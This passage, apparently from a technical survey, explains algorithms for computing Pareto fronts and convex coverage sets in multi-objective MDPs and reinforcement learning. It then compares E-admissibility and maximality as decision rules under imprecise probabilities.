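The third solve replaces the corner at 0.43 with two new ones, at 1/2 and 1/6. It also shows that no policy scores above 7.35 at $w = 0.43$, so the bounds at the new corners are much smaller. Solving at those corners finds nothing better, and the algorithm stops after five solves with three vectors. It never returns (10, 2.5), because that policy is not the best at any weight the algorithm tries.

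It is enough to check the corners. In each region between corners, one stored vector is the best of those found so far, so the current score is linear in the weights. The true function $V^*$ is convex, so the possible improvement, $V^*$ minus the current score, is also convex in that region. A convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so if no improvement is possible at the corners, none is possible between them. Cheng proved this in 1988.

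The bounds also let a user stop early. Roijers and colleagues measure each possible improvement as a share of the optimistic score. After the third solve above, the shares are 8.9% and 3.8%, so a user who tolerates a 10% loss can stop there, since no weighted sum would lose them more than that. This guarantee requires an exact solver, because if a learning algorithm returns a mediocre policy at some weight, OLS treats its score as an upper bound and may discard corners where better policies exist.

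With two objectives and $N$ vectors in the final set, OLS needs at most about $2N - 1$ solves: $N$ to find the vectors and one for each corner between neighbours. With three objectives, there are roughly twice as many corners as vectors. With more than three, the number of corners can grow much faster than the number of vectors.

### Weights as beliefs

Cheng was working on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent can't see the current state and instead keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. A plan has some value in each hidden state, and its expected value is the average of these values weighted by the belief. This is the same calculation as a weighted sum of objectives. The best expected value is therefore a piecewise-linear convex function of the belief, and algorithms that find the useful plans in a POMDP can also find the useful policies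 in a MOMDP.

White and Kim connected multi-objective MDPs (MOMDPs) to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) in 1980, in *Solution Procedures for Vector Criterion Markov Decision Processes*. The weight on an objective can be treated as the probability the agent assigns to that objective being the only one that counts. A MOMDP differs from an ordinary POMDP, and is easier, because these weights stay fixed during a run. Observations change the belief in a POMDP, but nothing the agent sees in a MOMDP shows which objective counts.

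POMDP researchers rarely use Cheng's algorithm because its running time is exponential in the number of hidden states, and realistic problems have many. But hidden states correspond to objectives, and many multi-objective problems have only a few objectives, so Roijers and colleagues revived the algorithm. They added the priorities in step 4 because Cheng had assumed that checking a corner takes little computation, while in multi-objective problems it requires solving a whole decision problem.

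Regan and Boutilier used another POMDP method, the witness algorithm, in their 2010 paper *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*. The designer in their problem knows only that the reward function lies within some range. They call a policy "non-dominated" if it is optimal for at least one reward function in that range, so the set of these policies resembles a convex coverage set rather than a Pareto set.

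### Convex hull value iteration

OLS treats the solver as a black box. Convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (2008), instead handles all weightings at once. It uses the same set-valued backup as White's algorithm for the Pareto set, but after each backup it keeps only the vectors that are best under some weighting.

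This pruning is safe because the weights can go inside the backup's sum, as they can for a policy's value vector. For any given $\mathbf{w}$, the best combination therefore uses the best vector for that $\mathbf{w}$ in every next state, so a vector that isn't best under any weighting is never needed.

It also means most combinations are never needed. In the earlier set-valued backup example, action $a$ led to state $x$, with the set {(4,0), (0,4)}, or state $y$, with the set {(6,0), (2,2)}. In $x$, (4,0) is best when $w \ge 1/2$. In $y$, (2,2) is best when $w \le 1/3$. No weighting makes both vectors best, so the algorithm can ignore their combination, (2.5,0.5), without comparing it with anything. With action $b$ included, the Pareto backup kept four vectors for the starting state, while convex pruning keeps three because (1.5,1.5) is unsupported.

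With two objectives, $k$ next states and $n$ vectors for each, at most $k(n-1)+1$ combinations can be best under some weighting, apart from ties. For ten next states with ten vectors each, that is at most 91 combinations, while a Pareto backup may have to consider ten billion. In the three-action example, the Pareto backup stored more than a million vectors after twenty steps at $\gamma = 0.9$. Convex pruning needs to keep only two, because under every weighting either always taking $a_1$ or always taking $a_2$ is best.

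Convex pruning costs more per vector, however. To test whether one vector Pareto-dominates another, one only has to compare the two. But it may take several vectors together to beat an unsupported one, so the test for a vector $\mathbf{u}$ against a set $U$ is a small linear program that looks for weights favouring $\mathbf{u}$:

$$\max_{\mathbf{w},\,x}\ x \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{u}-\mathbf{u}') \ge x \ \text{ for all } \mathbf{u}'\in U, \quad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

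The algorithm keeps $\mathbf{u}$ if the largest $x$ is positive. On small problems, solving these programs can take longer than pruning saves.

### Walking along the edges

Li and colleagues prove that corners joined by an edge of the polytope of attainable values almost always belong to deterministic policies that differ in the action at only one state. An algorithm can therefore start at any corner of the Pareto front and find its neighbours by changing the action at one state at a time. This avoids both repeated solving and sets of vectors.

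This is because the policies at both ends of an edge are optimal under the same weights. For fixed weights, an optimal policy chooses the best action separately in each state. If the two policies differed in two states, actions would have to tie in both states at exactly the same weights, which would be a coincidence. "Almost always" means for all transition probabilities and rewards except a set of measure zero. Hand-made test problems are more likely than most to be exceptions because they repeat round numbers.

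The algorithm solves one ordinary MDP, with any positive weights, to get a first policy. It then repeats the following steps for each policy it has found:

1. Evaluate every policy that differs from it in one state, and discard those that another of these neighbours dominates.
2. Compute the convex hull, in the geometric sense, of the remaining value vectors and the current one.
3. Keep the edges and faces that touch the current vector and belong to the Pareto front, and add their other corners to the list of policies to explore.

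The third step uses each face's one or more perpendicular directions, which correspond to weightings. A face is on the Pareto front if some non-negative combination of these directions is positive on every objective.

In the two-state example, suppose the first solve gives (12.5, 2). Changing the action in the first state gives (6.5, 8), and changing the action in the second state instead gives (10, 2.5). Neither of these two points dominates the other, but (10, 2.5) lies below the segment from (12.5, 2) to (6.5, 8), so the second step removes it. From (6.5, 8), changing the action in the second state gives (4, 8.5), and the search is complete.

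If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, Li and colleagues guarantee that the search finds the whole front, outside the exceptional cases. This works because every corner of the front is connected to another by an edge that is also on the front. The search visits each corner once and evaluates $|S|(|A|-1)$ neighbours at each visit. Evaluating a fixed policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one, which OLS must do at every step. OLS also returns only the corners, while this search returns the edges and faces between them, so a user can see which policies are worth mixing.

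Li and colleagues ran small experiments. They first compared the search with a benchmark that evaluates all deterministic policies, on problems with three objectives, five or eight states, and five to seven actions. The search always found every face of the true front, while the benchmark's running time grew exponentially. A problem with eight states and seven actions has 5,764,801 deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours. In a second comparison, with four objectives, OLS slowed down sharply as the problems grew, and the search did not. The search requires a fully known MDP, whereas OLS can use any single-objective solver, including a learning algorithm. If the transition probabilities are learned, errors in evaluating the neighbours could lead the search along the wrong edges, a problem that Li and colleagues leave for future work.

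Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, extend the geometry to problems that measure the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted total. They assume that under every stationary policy the system settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, whatever the starting state. They show that the policies at adjacent corners again differ in exactly one state, so a policy can reach any point on an edge by randomising in that state alone.

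They also give the required probability. Suppose the user wants a fraction $b$ of the first policy's average cost vector and $1-b$ of the second's, and the policies spend shares $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ of their time in the state where they differ. The agent should then take the first policy's action there with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}$$

For an even split with $\nu_1 = 0.2$ and $\nu_2 = 0.6$, this gives $\alpha = 0.25$. The first policy's action is needed less often because that policy keeps the system away from the state for longer.

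Luo and Pappas apply the result to a sensor that must save energy while keeping a remote receiver's estimates accurate. Each corner of the front is a threshold policy, which transmits only when the state passes a certain level. Since the form of these policies is known in advance, one can compute the whole front without solving any MDPs.

### Reusing what other weightings have taught

Larger problems require learned approximations, and training a separate policy for each weighting wastes data. Generalised policy improvement reuses stored policies for new weights. Suppose the agent has estimated, for each stored policy $\pi_i$, the vector $\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$ of returns from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi_i$ afterwards. Given new weights $\mathbf{w}$, it takes the action

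$$\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

With exact estimates, the resulting policy scores at least as well under $\mathbf{w}$ as every stored policy, and it can do better. In the two-state example, suppose the agent has stored only the extreme policies, worth (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2), and the weight is 0.43. Following the first policy from the next step on adds (3, 3.5) to any immediate reward, and following the second adds (7.5, 1), which scores higher at this weight. Since the second policy's addition is the same whatever the agent does now, the best actions are those with the best immediate rewards, which are (1, 5) in the first state and (10, 1) in the second. These actions make up the middle policy, worth (6.5, 8), which the agent finds without further training.

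Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues combined this rule with linear support in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023). Their method, GPI-LS, next trains at the corner weight where generalised policy improvement gains the most over the stored policies. In the example, the gain at the corner weight 0.43 is 0.80. OLS ranks corners by what an unknown policy might achieve. GPI-LS instead uses an improvement the agent can already make, so its ranking is less sensitive to loose upper bounds, although errors in the learned estimates can still distort it.

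Envelope Q-learning, from Yang, Sun and Narasimhan's *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), trains one network for all weightings instead of storing separate policies. The network takes the weights as an extra input and outputs a value vector for each action. To update the estimate for $\mathbf{w}$, the algorithm compares next-state value vectors estimated for $\mathbf{w}$ and other weightings, and uses the one that scores highest under $\mathbf{w}$. A good solution for one weighting can therefore improve the estimates for neighbouring ones.

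### Why almost every weighting returns a corner

A network that takes weights as input has to learn how the best value vector changes with the weights. Lu and colleagues point out that in a finite problem this vector stays constant over ranges of weights and jumps between them. In the two-state example, every weight between 1/6 and 1/2 gives (6.5, 8), and every weight above 1/2 gives (12.5, 2). At $w = 1/2$, all the points on the edge between these two vectors tie, so a user who chooses this weight gets an arbitrary one of them.

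This is harmless for a user with a linear utility, who needs only the corners, but it makes training harder. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes both components of the target by 6. Near the jump, the two policies have almost equal scores, so a small estimation error can make the network switch from one to the other. Each switch changes the targets for the next update, and Lu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable.

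CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning) adds a bonus to every objective's reward. The bonus is $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices among actions. Entropy is strongly concave, so the bonus bends the flat edges of the front outward. Every weighting with positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights.

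The three-action example, with rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), shows the effect. With the bonus, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 0.2$, this gives the following values, not counting the bonus itself:

| Weight $w$ | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | (0,3) | (0.16, 2.83) |
| 0.45 | (0,3) | (0.56, 2.41) |
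| 0.50 | any point from (0,3) to (3,0) | (1.48, 1.48) |
| 0.55 | (3,0) | (2.41, 0.56) |
| 0.60 | (3,0) | (2.83, 0.16) |

Because of the bonus, the policy at $w = 0.5$ takes the inferior action $a_3$ about 4% of the time, so it gets (1.48, 1.48) instead of (1.5, 1.5). A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this loss but makes the change around $w = 0.5$ more abrupt.

Lu and colleagues tested CAPQL on four simulated robots, with five random seeds each, and measured the average weighted return over ten random weightings. CAPQL learned faster than envelope Q-learning on all four, ended with higher returns, and varied much less between seeds. They also trained one of the robots with bonus strengths from 0.02 to 0.8. Stronger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but the strongest lowered the final return, which is consistent with the table.

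These results support the argument about instability but do not settle it. Entropy bonuses also improve exploration in single-objective problems, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the shape of the front. The test weightings were also all within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, so the results provide little evidence about users who care mainly about one objective.

### Choosing weights for an even spread

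Once the front is smooth, one can also choose weights to spread the solutions evenly. As the earlier example with the curve $V_2 = 1 - V_1^2$ showed, evenly spaced weights often fail to do this. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, start from the speed $v(w)$ at which the solution moves along the front as the weight changes. Adding up the speed gives the fraction of the front's length that lies behind the solution at weight $w$:

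$$\Phi(w) = \frac{\int_0^w v(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 v(p)\,dp}$$

To get $N+1$ evenly spaced solutions, one inverts this function and uses the weights $w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N)$. For five solutions on the curve above, these weights are about 0, 0.41, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.67, and the solutions have $V_1$ = 0, 0.34, 0.61, 0.82 and 1. The evenly spaced weights 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give $V_1$ = 0, 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 1, so the last two solves find the same solution.

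$\Phi$ is usually unknown, so SURF alternates between solving at the current weights and estimating $\Phi$ from the distances between the solutions. For two objectives, Jiang and colleagues prove that under certain smoothness conditions the error in this estimate shrinks geometrically to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$. They report that SURF gives more even coverage than the baselines on bandit problems, MO-Gymnasium tasks and language model training.

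The smoothness conditions exclude the polytopes of ordinary finite MDPs, where the speed is zero except at the jumps. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which smooths the front much as CAPQL's bonus does. Even spacing also differs from the goal of OLS, which concentrates its search where a user could lose the most. Distance along the front depends on the units of the objectives, so measuring one objective in grams instead of kilograms would change which solutions count as evenly spaced.

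### How much smaller and cheaper the set is

The most detailed measurements come from coordination graphs, where several agents each choose an action once and the team's payoff is a sum of terms that involve only a few agents each. Roijers and colleagues compared two algorithms that eliminate one agent at a time and are otherwise nearly identical. One keeps every vector that is Pareto-optimal within the part of the problem it is working on, while the other keeps only those that are best under some weighting. With five objectives and random payoffs, the average sizes of the final sets were:

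| Agents | Pareto coverage set | Convex coverage set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 230 | 65 |
| 30 | 51,745 | 1,575 |

The Pareto set was 3.5 times as large as the convex coverage set with 10 agents and 33 times as large with 30. Convex pruning increased the running time on small problems and reduced it on large ones. "Mining Day" is a more realistic test in which a company assigns vans of workers to mines that yield gold and silver.

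| Problem | Time for the Pareto set | Time for the convex set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 5 objectives, 10 agents | 0.033 s | 0.238 s |
| Random, 5 objectives, 28 agents | 1,650 s | 228 s |
| Mining Day, 2 objectives, 60 agents | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Mining Day, 2 objectives, 100 agents | 21 s | 5.9 s |

OLS was faster still with few objectives. On random problems with two objectives, it handled 110 agents in 71 seconds, while the convex elimination algorithm needed 74 seconds for 85 agents. Tolerating a 1% loss cut the time for 110 agents to 1.3 seconds and the set from 44.5 vectors to 5.5 on average. But with five objectives and 25 agents, OLS was slower than elimination even with a 10% tolerance, because there were so many corners.

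These are one-shot decisions, and most of the payoffs are independent random numbers. The ratios may be quite different in a MOMDP, where they also depend on how many non-stationary policies the Pareto set has to include.

In *Multi-Objective Influence Diagrams with Possibly Optimal Policies*, Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2017) studied sequential decisions in which the user has already stated a few preferences between outcomes. These preferences rule out some weightings of the objectives. A policy is possibly optimal if it is best under at least one of the remaining weightings. It is undominated if no single alternative is at least as good under all of them and better under some. The undominated policies are the counterpart of the Pareto set in this setting.

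One of their examples is an oil prospector who can pay for a seismic test before deciding whether to drill, and who wants a high payoff and little environmental damage. Four policies are Pareto-optimal:

| Policy | Expected payoff | Expected damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test, then drill unless the result is bad | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, then drill only if the result is very good | 11 | 12.78 |
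| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the prospector prefers a payoff of 3 with no damage to a payoff of 6 with 4 units of damage. This eliminates the first policy, because its extra payoff over the second isn't worth the extra damage under any remaining weighting. The other three are undominated, but the cautious policy in the third row is unsupported, so only drilling without testing and doing nothing are possibly optimal.

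Marinescu and colleagues then generated 100 random problems of each size and gave each algorithm 20 minutes per problem. The table shows three of these sizes, all with five decisions. Each algorithm's averages and medians cover only the problems it solved.

| Objectives | Chance variables | Undominated: solved, average, median | Possibly optimal: solved, average, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
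| 2 | 15 | 100, 22, 1 | 100, 3, 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 95, 155, 4 | 97, 14, 4 |
| 5 | 35 | 88, 299, 2 | 92, 29, 2 |

On average, the possibly optimal sets were about a tenth as large as the undominated sets, or smaller. But the medians are the same, so in a typical problem a few stated preferences left only a handful of policies under either definition. The averages differ because the undominated set was very large in a minority of problems. An algorithm for the full Pareto set, which used no stated preferences, solved only 9 of the 100 problems in the first row, with an average of 2,714 value vectors. In that row, the user's preferences reduced the set more than the choice of definition did.

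## Whether a policy that no weighting favours may be chosen

An algorithm that returns a convex coverage set discards every unsupported policy before the user sees it. Whether a reasonable person could still want such a policy is closely related to a question decision theorists have argued about since the 1970s. In their version, a person knows what each option would yield in each possible state of the world but can't settle on a single probability for each state.

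### Choice with a set of probabilities

A gamble gives a payoff, measured in utility, for each state. Someone who can assign an exact probability to each state can pick the gamble with the highest expected utility. But the evidence may not support exact probabilities. In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) describe a traveller who is at least 80% sure that she will have eaten in a restaurant by 9 p.m., but who knows too little about the city to say how likely the restaurant is to be Chinese. One can represent her beliefs by the set of all probability distributions that fit what she knows. Each gamble then has a range of expected utilities, and the ranges of different gambles can overlap.

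The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed one rule for such cases, E-admissibility. The statistician Peter Walley defended another, maximality, in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of distributions and $A$ the set of available options. Then

$$f \text{ is E-admissible if for some } P \in \mathcal{P}: \quad E_P(f) \ge E_P(g) \text{ for all } g \in A$$

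$$f \text{ is maximal if for every } g \in A: \quad E_P(f) \ge E_P(g) \text{ for some } P \in \mathcal{P}$$

An option is E-admissible if, under at least one distribution in the set of distributions, it is at least as good as every alternative. It is maximal if, for each alternative, it is at least as good as that alternative under some distribution in the set. The distribution can differ from one alternative to the next, so every E-admissible option is also maximal. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, pictures the set as a committee whose members each hold one distribution. An option is E-admissible if some member ranks it top, and maximal if there is no alternative that every member prefers to it.

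In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) use three options to show how the rules differ. The probability $p$ of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Expected utility | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $f$ | 1 | 0 | $p$ | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| $g$ | 0 | 1 | $1-p$ | 0.25 to 0.75 |
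| $h$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The expected utilities of $f$ and $g$ add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5. Option $h$ is therefore never best, which means it isn't E-admissible. But it is maximal, because it beats $f$ when $p = 0.25$ and $g$ when $p = 0.75$. Option $h$ is the one option that Levi's rule forbids, yet a cautious person who looks only at each option's lowest expected utility would choose it.

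### From states to objectives

These rules apply to policies if objectives replace states and weights replace probabilities. A value vector then corresponds to a gamble, and a weighted sum to an expected utility. The earlier three-action example has the same structure as the three gambles. Dividing its values by 3 gives (1,0), (0,1) and a compromise worth 1/3 on each objective, whereas the third gamble is worth 0.4 in each state.

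If all weightings are admissible, a policy is E-admissible when it is best under at least one of them, so the E-admissible policies are exactly the convex hull $CH(\Pi)$. A convex coverage set keeps at least one best policy for every weighting, but it may drop others that tie, such as the policy with value (1.5,1.5).

The maximal policies are almost, but not exactly, the Pareto set. If weights may be zero, all the weight can fall on any one objective, so a policy $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ under every weighting only if it is strictly better on every objective. Maximality then rejects only policies that are worse than some alternative on every objective, so it keeps some dominated ones. In the example from Qiu and colleagues, (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2), but (0.8, 0.2) is still maximal, and even E-admissible, because the two tie when only the first objective counts.

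One remedy is to admit only positive weights. If $\pi'$ Pareto-dominates $\pi$, it then scores higher under every weighting. Conversely, if $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ on some objective, $\pi$ scores higher when nearly all the weight is on that objective. So $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ under every positive weighting exactly when it Pareto-dominates $\pi$, and the Pareto set consists of the policies that no other policy outscores under every positive weighting.

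Decision theorists usually prefer to remove dominated options before applying either rule, as Troffaes (2007) does in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*. Bradley shows why E-admissibility needs this step too, using one bet that pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads and another that pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. If the coin is certain to land tails every time, the bets tie, so someone who can't rule this out must count the second bet as E-admissible. Once dominated policies are removed, the maximal policies are again the Pareto set, even if weights can be zero.

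Narrowing the weight set ends the match with the Pareto set. The table shows the effect on $\pi_3$, which scores 1 under every weighting.

| Weights admitted on objective 1 | Scores of $\pi_1$ | Scores of $\pi_2$ | Is $\pi_3$ E-admissible? | Is $\pi_3$ maximal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | no | yes |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 2.25 | 0.75 to 2.25 | no | yes |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 to 1.8 | 1.2 to 1.8 | no | no |

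If the weights are restricted to the range 0.4 to 0.6, both $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ beat $\pi_3$ at every weight, so $\pi_3$ fails even the more lenient rule. It remains in the Pareto set of constant policies because Pareto dominance ignores the weight set. For $\pi_3$ to stay maximal, the weight set must include a weight of at most 1/3 and another of at least 2/3. A user who considers the two objectives roughly equally important may therefore have no use for $\pi_3$ under either rule.

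When Marinescu and colleagues compared "possibly optimal" and "undominated" policies, they were in effect comparing these two rules after the user had narrowed the weights. Troffaes points out that narrowing the set can only remove options under either rule. But Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) note that both rules can return anything from a single option to all of them.

### When the two rules agree

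Walley proved that the rules select the same options when the set of options is convex and the set of probabilities is closed and convex. The set of options is convex if every mixture of options is also an option. The set of probabilities is closed if it includes its boundary.

Schervish and colleagues prove a slightly more general result. If an option isn't best under any distribution in a closed convex set, then some mixture of the E-admissible options has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. When that mixture is available, the original option isn't maximal either. In the three-gamble example, tossing a fair coin to choose between $f$ and $g$ has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the probabilities, which is higher than the sure 0.4.

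One way to see why this works, with finitely many options and their mixtures, is to imagine a game. One player picks a mixture $m$, and an opponent picks a distribution $P$ to make the advantage of $m$ over $g$ as small as possible. Since $g$ is never best, a player who sees $P$ first can always get a positive advantage. If the set is closed, the smallest of these advantages is also positive. By the minimax theorem, the player can secure the same advantage without seeing $P$:

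$$\max_m \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\,[E_P(m) - E_P(g)] = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \max_m\,[E_P(m) - E_P(g)] > 0$$

The mixture theorem in the section on the convex coverage set covers the case in which all weightings are admissible. By Walley's theorem, mixing also removes the difference between the rules when the weight set is narrower. Without mixtures, the difference remains. Jansen and colleagues remark that every undominated option is E-admissible if all probabilities are admissible, but $\pi_3$ is a counterexample when the options are a finite list.

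The set of all positive weightings is not closed, because it leaves out the weightings with zeros. Schervish and colleagues show that the rules still agree on such an open set if the options are the mixtures of a finite list, but they may disagree if there are infinitely many basic options. In the earlier problem, the agent can choose any reward on the quarter-circle from (1,0) to (0,1). The policy worth (1,0) is best only when all the weight is on the first objective, so no positive weighting makes it best. But every other policy or mixture gets less on the first objective, so it is worse than (1,0) when the weight on that objective is close enough to 1. The policy worth (1,0) is therefore maximal but not E-admissible, even though mixtures are available.

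Schervish and colleagues also give a counterexample with only three basic options, in which the set of probabilities includes part of its boundary but not all of it. The payoffs in three states are $f_1 = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, $f_2 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $g = (-1.8, 1.2, 0.2)$, so the expected utilities are

$$E_P(f_1) = 0.2, \qquad E_P(f_2) = p_1, \qquad E_P(g) = 0.2 - 2p_1 + p_2$$

The set contains the distributions with $p_1 \le 1/3$ and $p_2 \le 2p_1$, except that $p_2$ must be strictly less than $2p_1$ when $p_1 \le 0.2$. Option $g$ is never best. When $p_1 \le 0.2$, it is worth less than $f_1$, and when $p_1 > 0.2$, it is worth at most 0.2, which is less than $f_2$. Yet no mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is worth more than $g$ at every distribution in the set. Option $f_1$ alone is not, because it ties with $g$ at $(0.3, 0.6, 0.1)$. When $p_1 < 0.2$, any mixture that gives $f_2$ some probability is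 worth less than 0.2, while $g$ comes arbitrarily close to 0.2 as $p_2$ approaches $2p_1$.

All three options tie at the missing point $(0.2, 0.4, 0.4)$, so adding this one distribution would make $g$ E-admissible. The same options are maximal with or without it. Schervish and colleagues count this in favour of E-admissibility, because a person's choices under that rule reveal more about which probabilities they accept. The example matters little for policies, because only a weight set with an odd boundary would cause this problem, and it matters much more whether mixtures are available.

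### Levi's case against unsupported options

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends his rule with three gambles. Gamble $G_1$ wins \$55 in the first state and loses \$45 in the second, $G_2$ does the reverse, and $R$ pays nothing. The expected values of $G_1$ and $G_2$ always add up to \$10, so at least one of them is worth \$5 or more, and $R$ can't be best whatever the probabilities of the states. A person who has a definite probability for each state but can't work out what it is should therefore still reject $R$.

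This argument also applies to users whose weights exist but are unknown at the time of planning. Once the price of pollution credits is known, an unsupported transport policy will not be the best one at that price. It is also not the best choice if the operator chooses before learning the price, by assigning probabilities to the possible prices and maximising the expected score, because the average of the weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

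Levi's own rule is for a different situation, in which there is no definite probability to discover. A person may recognise several distributions as permissible because they have no good reason to rule any of them out. Levi holds that they may then choose any option that is best under at least one of these distributions, but no other. He compares this with belief, where one should not judge a claim true after ruling it out as impossible.

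He also objects that maximality discards information about how much better one option is than another. If each gamble instead wins \$45 or loses \$55, $R$ is best when the probability of the first state is between 0.45 and 0.55, so all three options are E-admissible. Maximality can't distinguish this case from the original because in both cases, for any two options, each beats the other under some distribution, so all three are maximal.

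The same is true of the Pareto set. Replacing $\pi_3$, which has value (1,1), with a policy of value (2,2) would make the compromise best for all weights from 1/3 to 2/3. The Pareto set contains the compromise in either case, so the user cannot tell from membership alone whether any weighting favours it.

In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) had already extended his approach to conflicts between values. He denies that a rational person must always have a single ranking that balances all their values. They may have to act before resolving the conflict, in which case the act must be admissible but need not be optimal. This is close to the decision support scenario, in which nobody can state the weights at any stage.

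In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi, 2006), the conflict is between two politicians, George and Tony, who have to agree on a policy for the Iraq War. They value the possible consequences alike but disagree about how likely they are. With the best option for each man scaled to 1 and the worst to 0, their expected utilities are:

| Option | George | Tony |
| --- | --- | --- |
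| Stay the course | 1 | 0 |
| Phased withdrawal | $x$ | $y$ |
| Cut and run | 0 | 1 |

Levi allows every weighted average of the two men's valuations. If $x$ and $y$ are both below 0.5, the compromise, phased withdrawal, scores below 0.5 under every average, while one of the other options scores at least 0.5, so the compromise is forbidden. Levi calls it "second worst" because both men place it closer to their worst option than to their best. If $x$ and $y$ are both at least 0.5, the compromise is best or tied for best under equal weights, so it is permitted.

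Being second worst in this sense is sufficient for exclusion but not necessary, although Levi describes it as both. Phased withdrawal is best under some average exactly when $x + y \ge 1$, so it is also excluded when $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.2$, even though George then places it nearer to his best option than to his worst. On the same scale, $\pi_3$ has $x = y = 1/3$, so it is a clear case of a second-worst compromise.

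### The case for maximality

Maximality is based on preferences between two options. Following Walley, Troffaes says that a person prefers one option to another if they would pay something to exchange the second for the first. Someone who holds $h$, the sure 0.4, wouldn't pay to exchange it for $f$ or $g$, because either may be worth only 0.25. On this view, no available option is preferable to $h$, so there is no reason to forbid it. Levi can reply that, whatever the probability, at least one of $f$ and $g$ is better than $h$, although neither is better at every probability.

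Bradley's main argument against E-admissibility is that it makes choices inconsistent between menus. If someone would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, then steak should be an acceptable choice from a menu of all three. Bradley calls this union consistency, and E-admissibility violates it. The policy $\pi_3$ is E-admissible when the only alternative is $\pi_1$, since it is then best for $w \le 1/3$, and when the only alternative is $\pi_2$, since it is then best for $w \ge 2/3$. But when all three policies are available, Levi's rule excludes $\pi_3$.

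Levi accepts the violation and denies that it is irrational. In his view, a person who chooses an option need only regard it as best under one permissible valuation, and that valuation may differ from one choice to another. Here, weights below 1/3 favour $\pi_3$ in one of the smaller choices and weights above 2/3 favour it in the other, so no single weight favours it in both. This explains the pattern well, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that an acceptable choice must rest on a single valuation.

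Bradley distinguishes rules that endorse every option they select from rules that only reject options, as a vegetarian rejects the meat dishes on a menu without thinking the rest equally good. He thinks maximality works only as a rule of rejection, so he doesn't claim that every maximal option is a good choice. To show how lenient the rule is, he adds a tiny sure payment to the bet on ten heads in a row. If the coin never lands heads, this bet pays slightly more than a bet on one head, so it is maximal, even though it looks much worse in almost every other case. E-admissibility doesn't reject it either.

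This modest reading suits an algorithm that computes a set of candidates, because the algorithm only has to discard policies that the user can safely ignore, and the user makes the choice. Maximality discards a policy only if a single available policy is better under every admissible weighting. The resulting list is longer and may include many policies that no user wants.

### Choosing among the candidates

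After applying the rule, the user still has to pick one of the remaining options, and the order of these two steps can change the result. Levi allows a person to choose the E-admissible option with the best security level, such as the highest minimum expected utility. Walley allows the same tie-breaker among maximal options. With all weightings admissible, a policy's minimum score is its value on its worse objective. A user who applies this tie-breaker to the Pareto set $\{\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3\}$ picks $\pi_3$, with a minimum of 1. If they apply it to the convex coverage set, the best minimum they can get is 0, unless they can randomise.

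Bradley shows that Levi's two steps together can produce a further inconsistency. Suppose that any probability of the first state is permissible, and that the options are:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $t$ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $v$ | −1 | 8 | −1 |

If only $t$ and $u$ are available, both are E-admissible, and the tie-breaker selects $u$. Adding $v$ means $u$ is no longer E-admissible, because $t$ or $v$ is worth more than 4 at every probability. The tie-breaker then selects $t$, so the person switches from $u$ to $t$ because of an option they don't choose.

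Levi accepts such reversals as a consequence of not having a single ranking of the options, but they are harder to accept in a decision support system. If an algorithm discards unsupported policies and the user then picks the remaining policy with the best worst-case objective, adding a policy that the user rejects can cause the algorithm to discard the one they would have picked. Applying the same tie-breaker to the maximal options selects $u$ from both menus.

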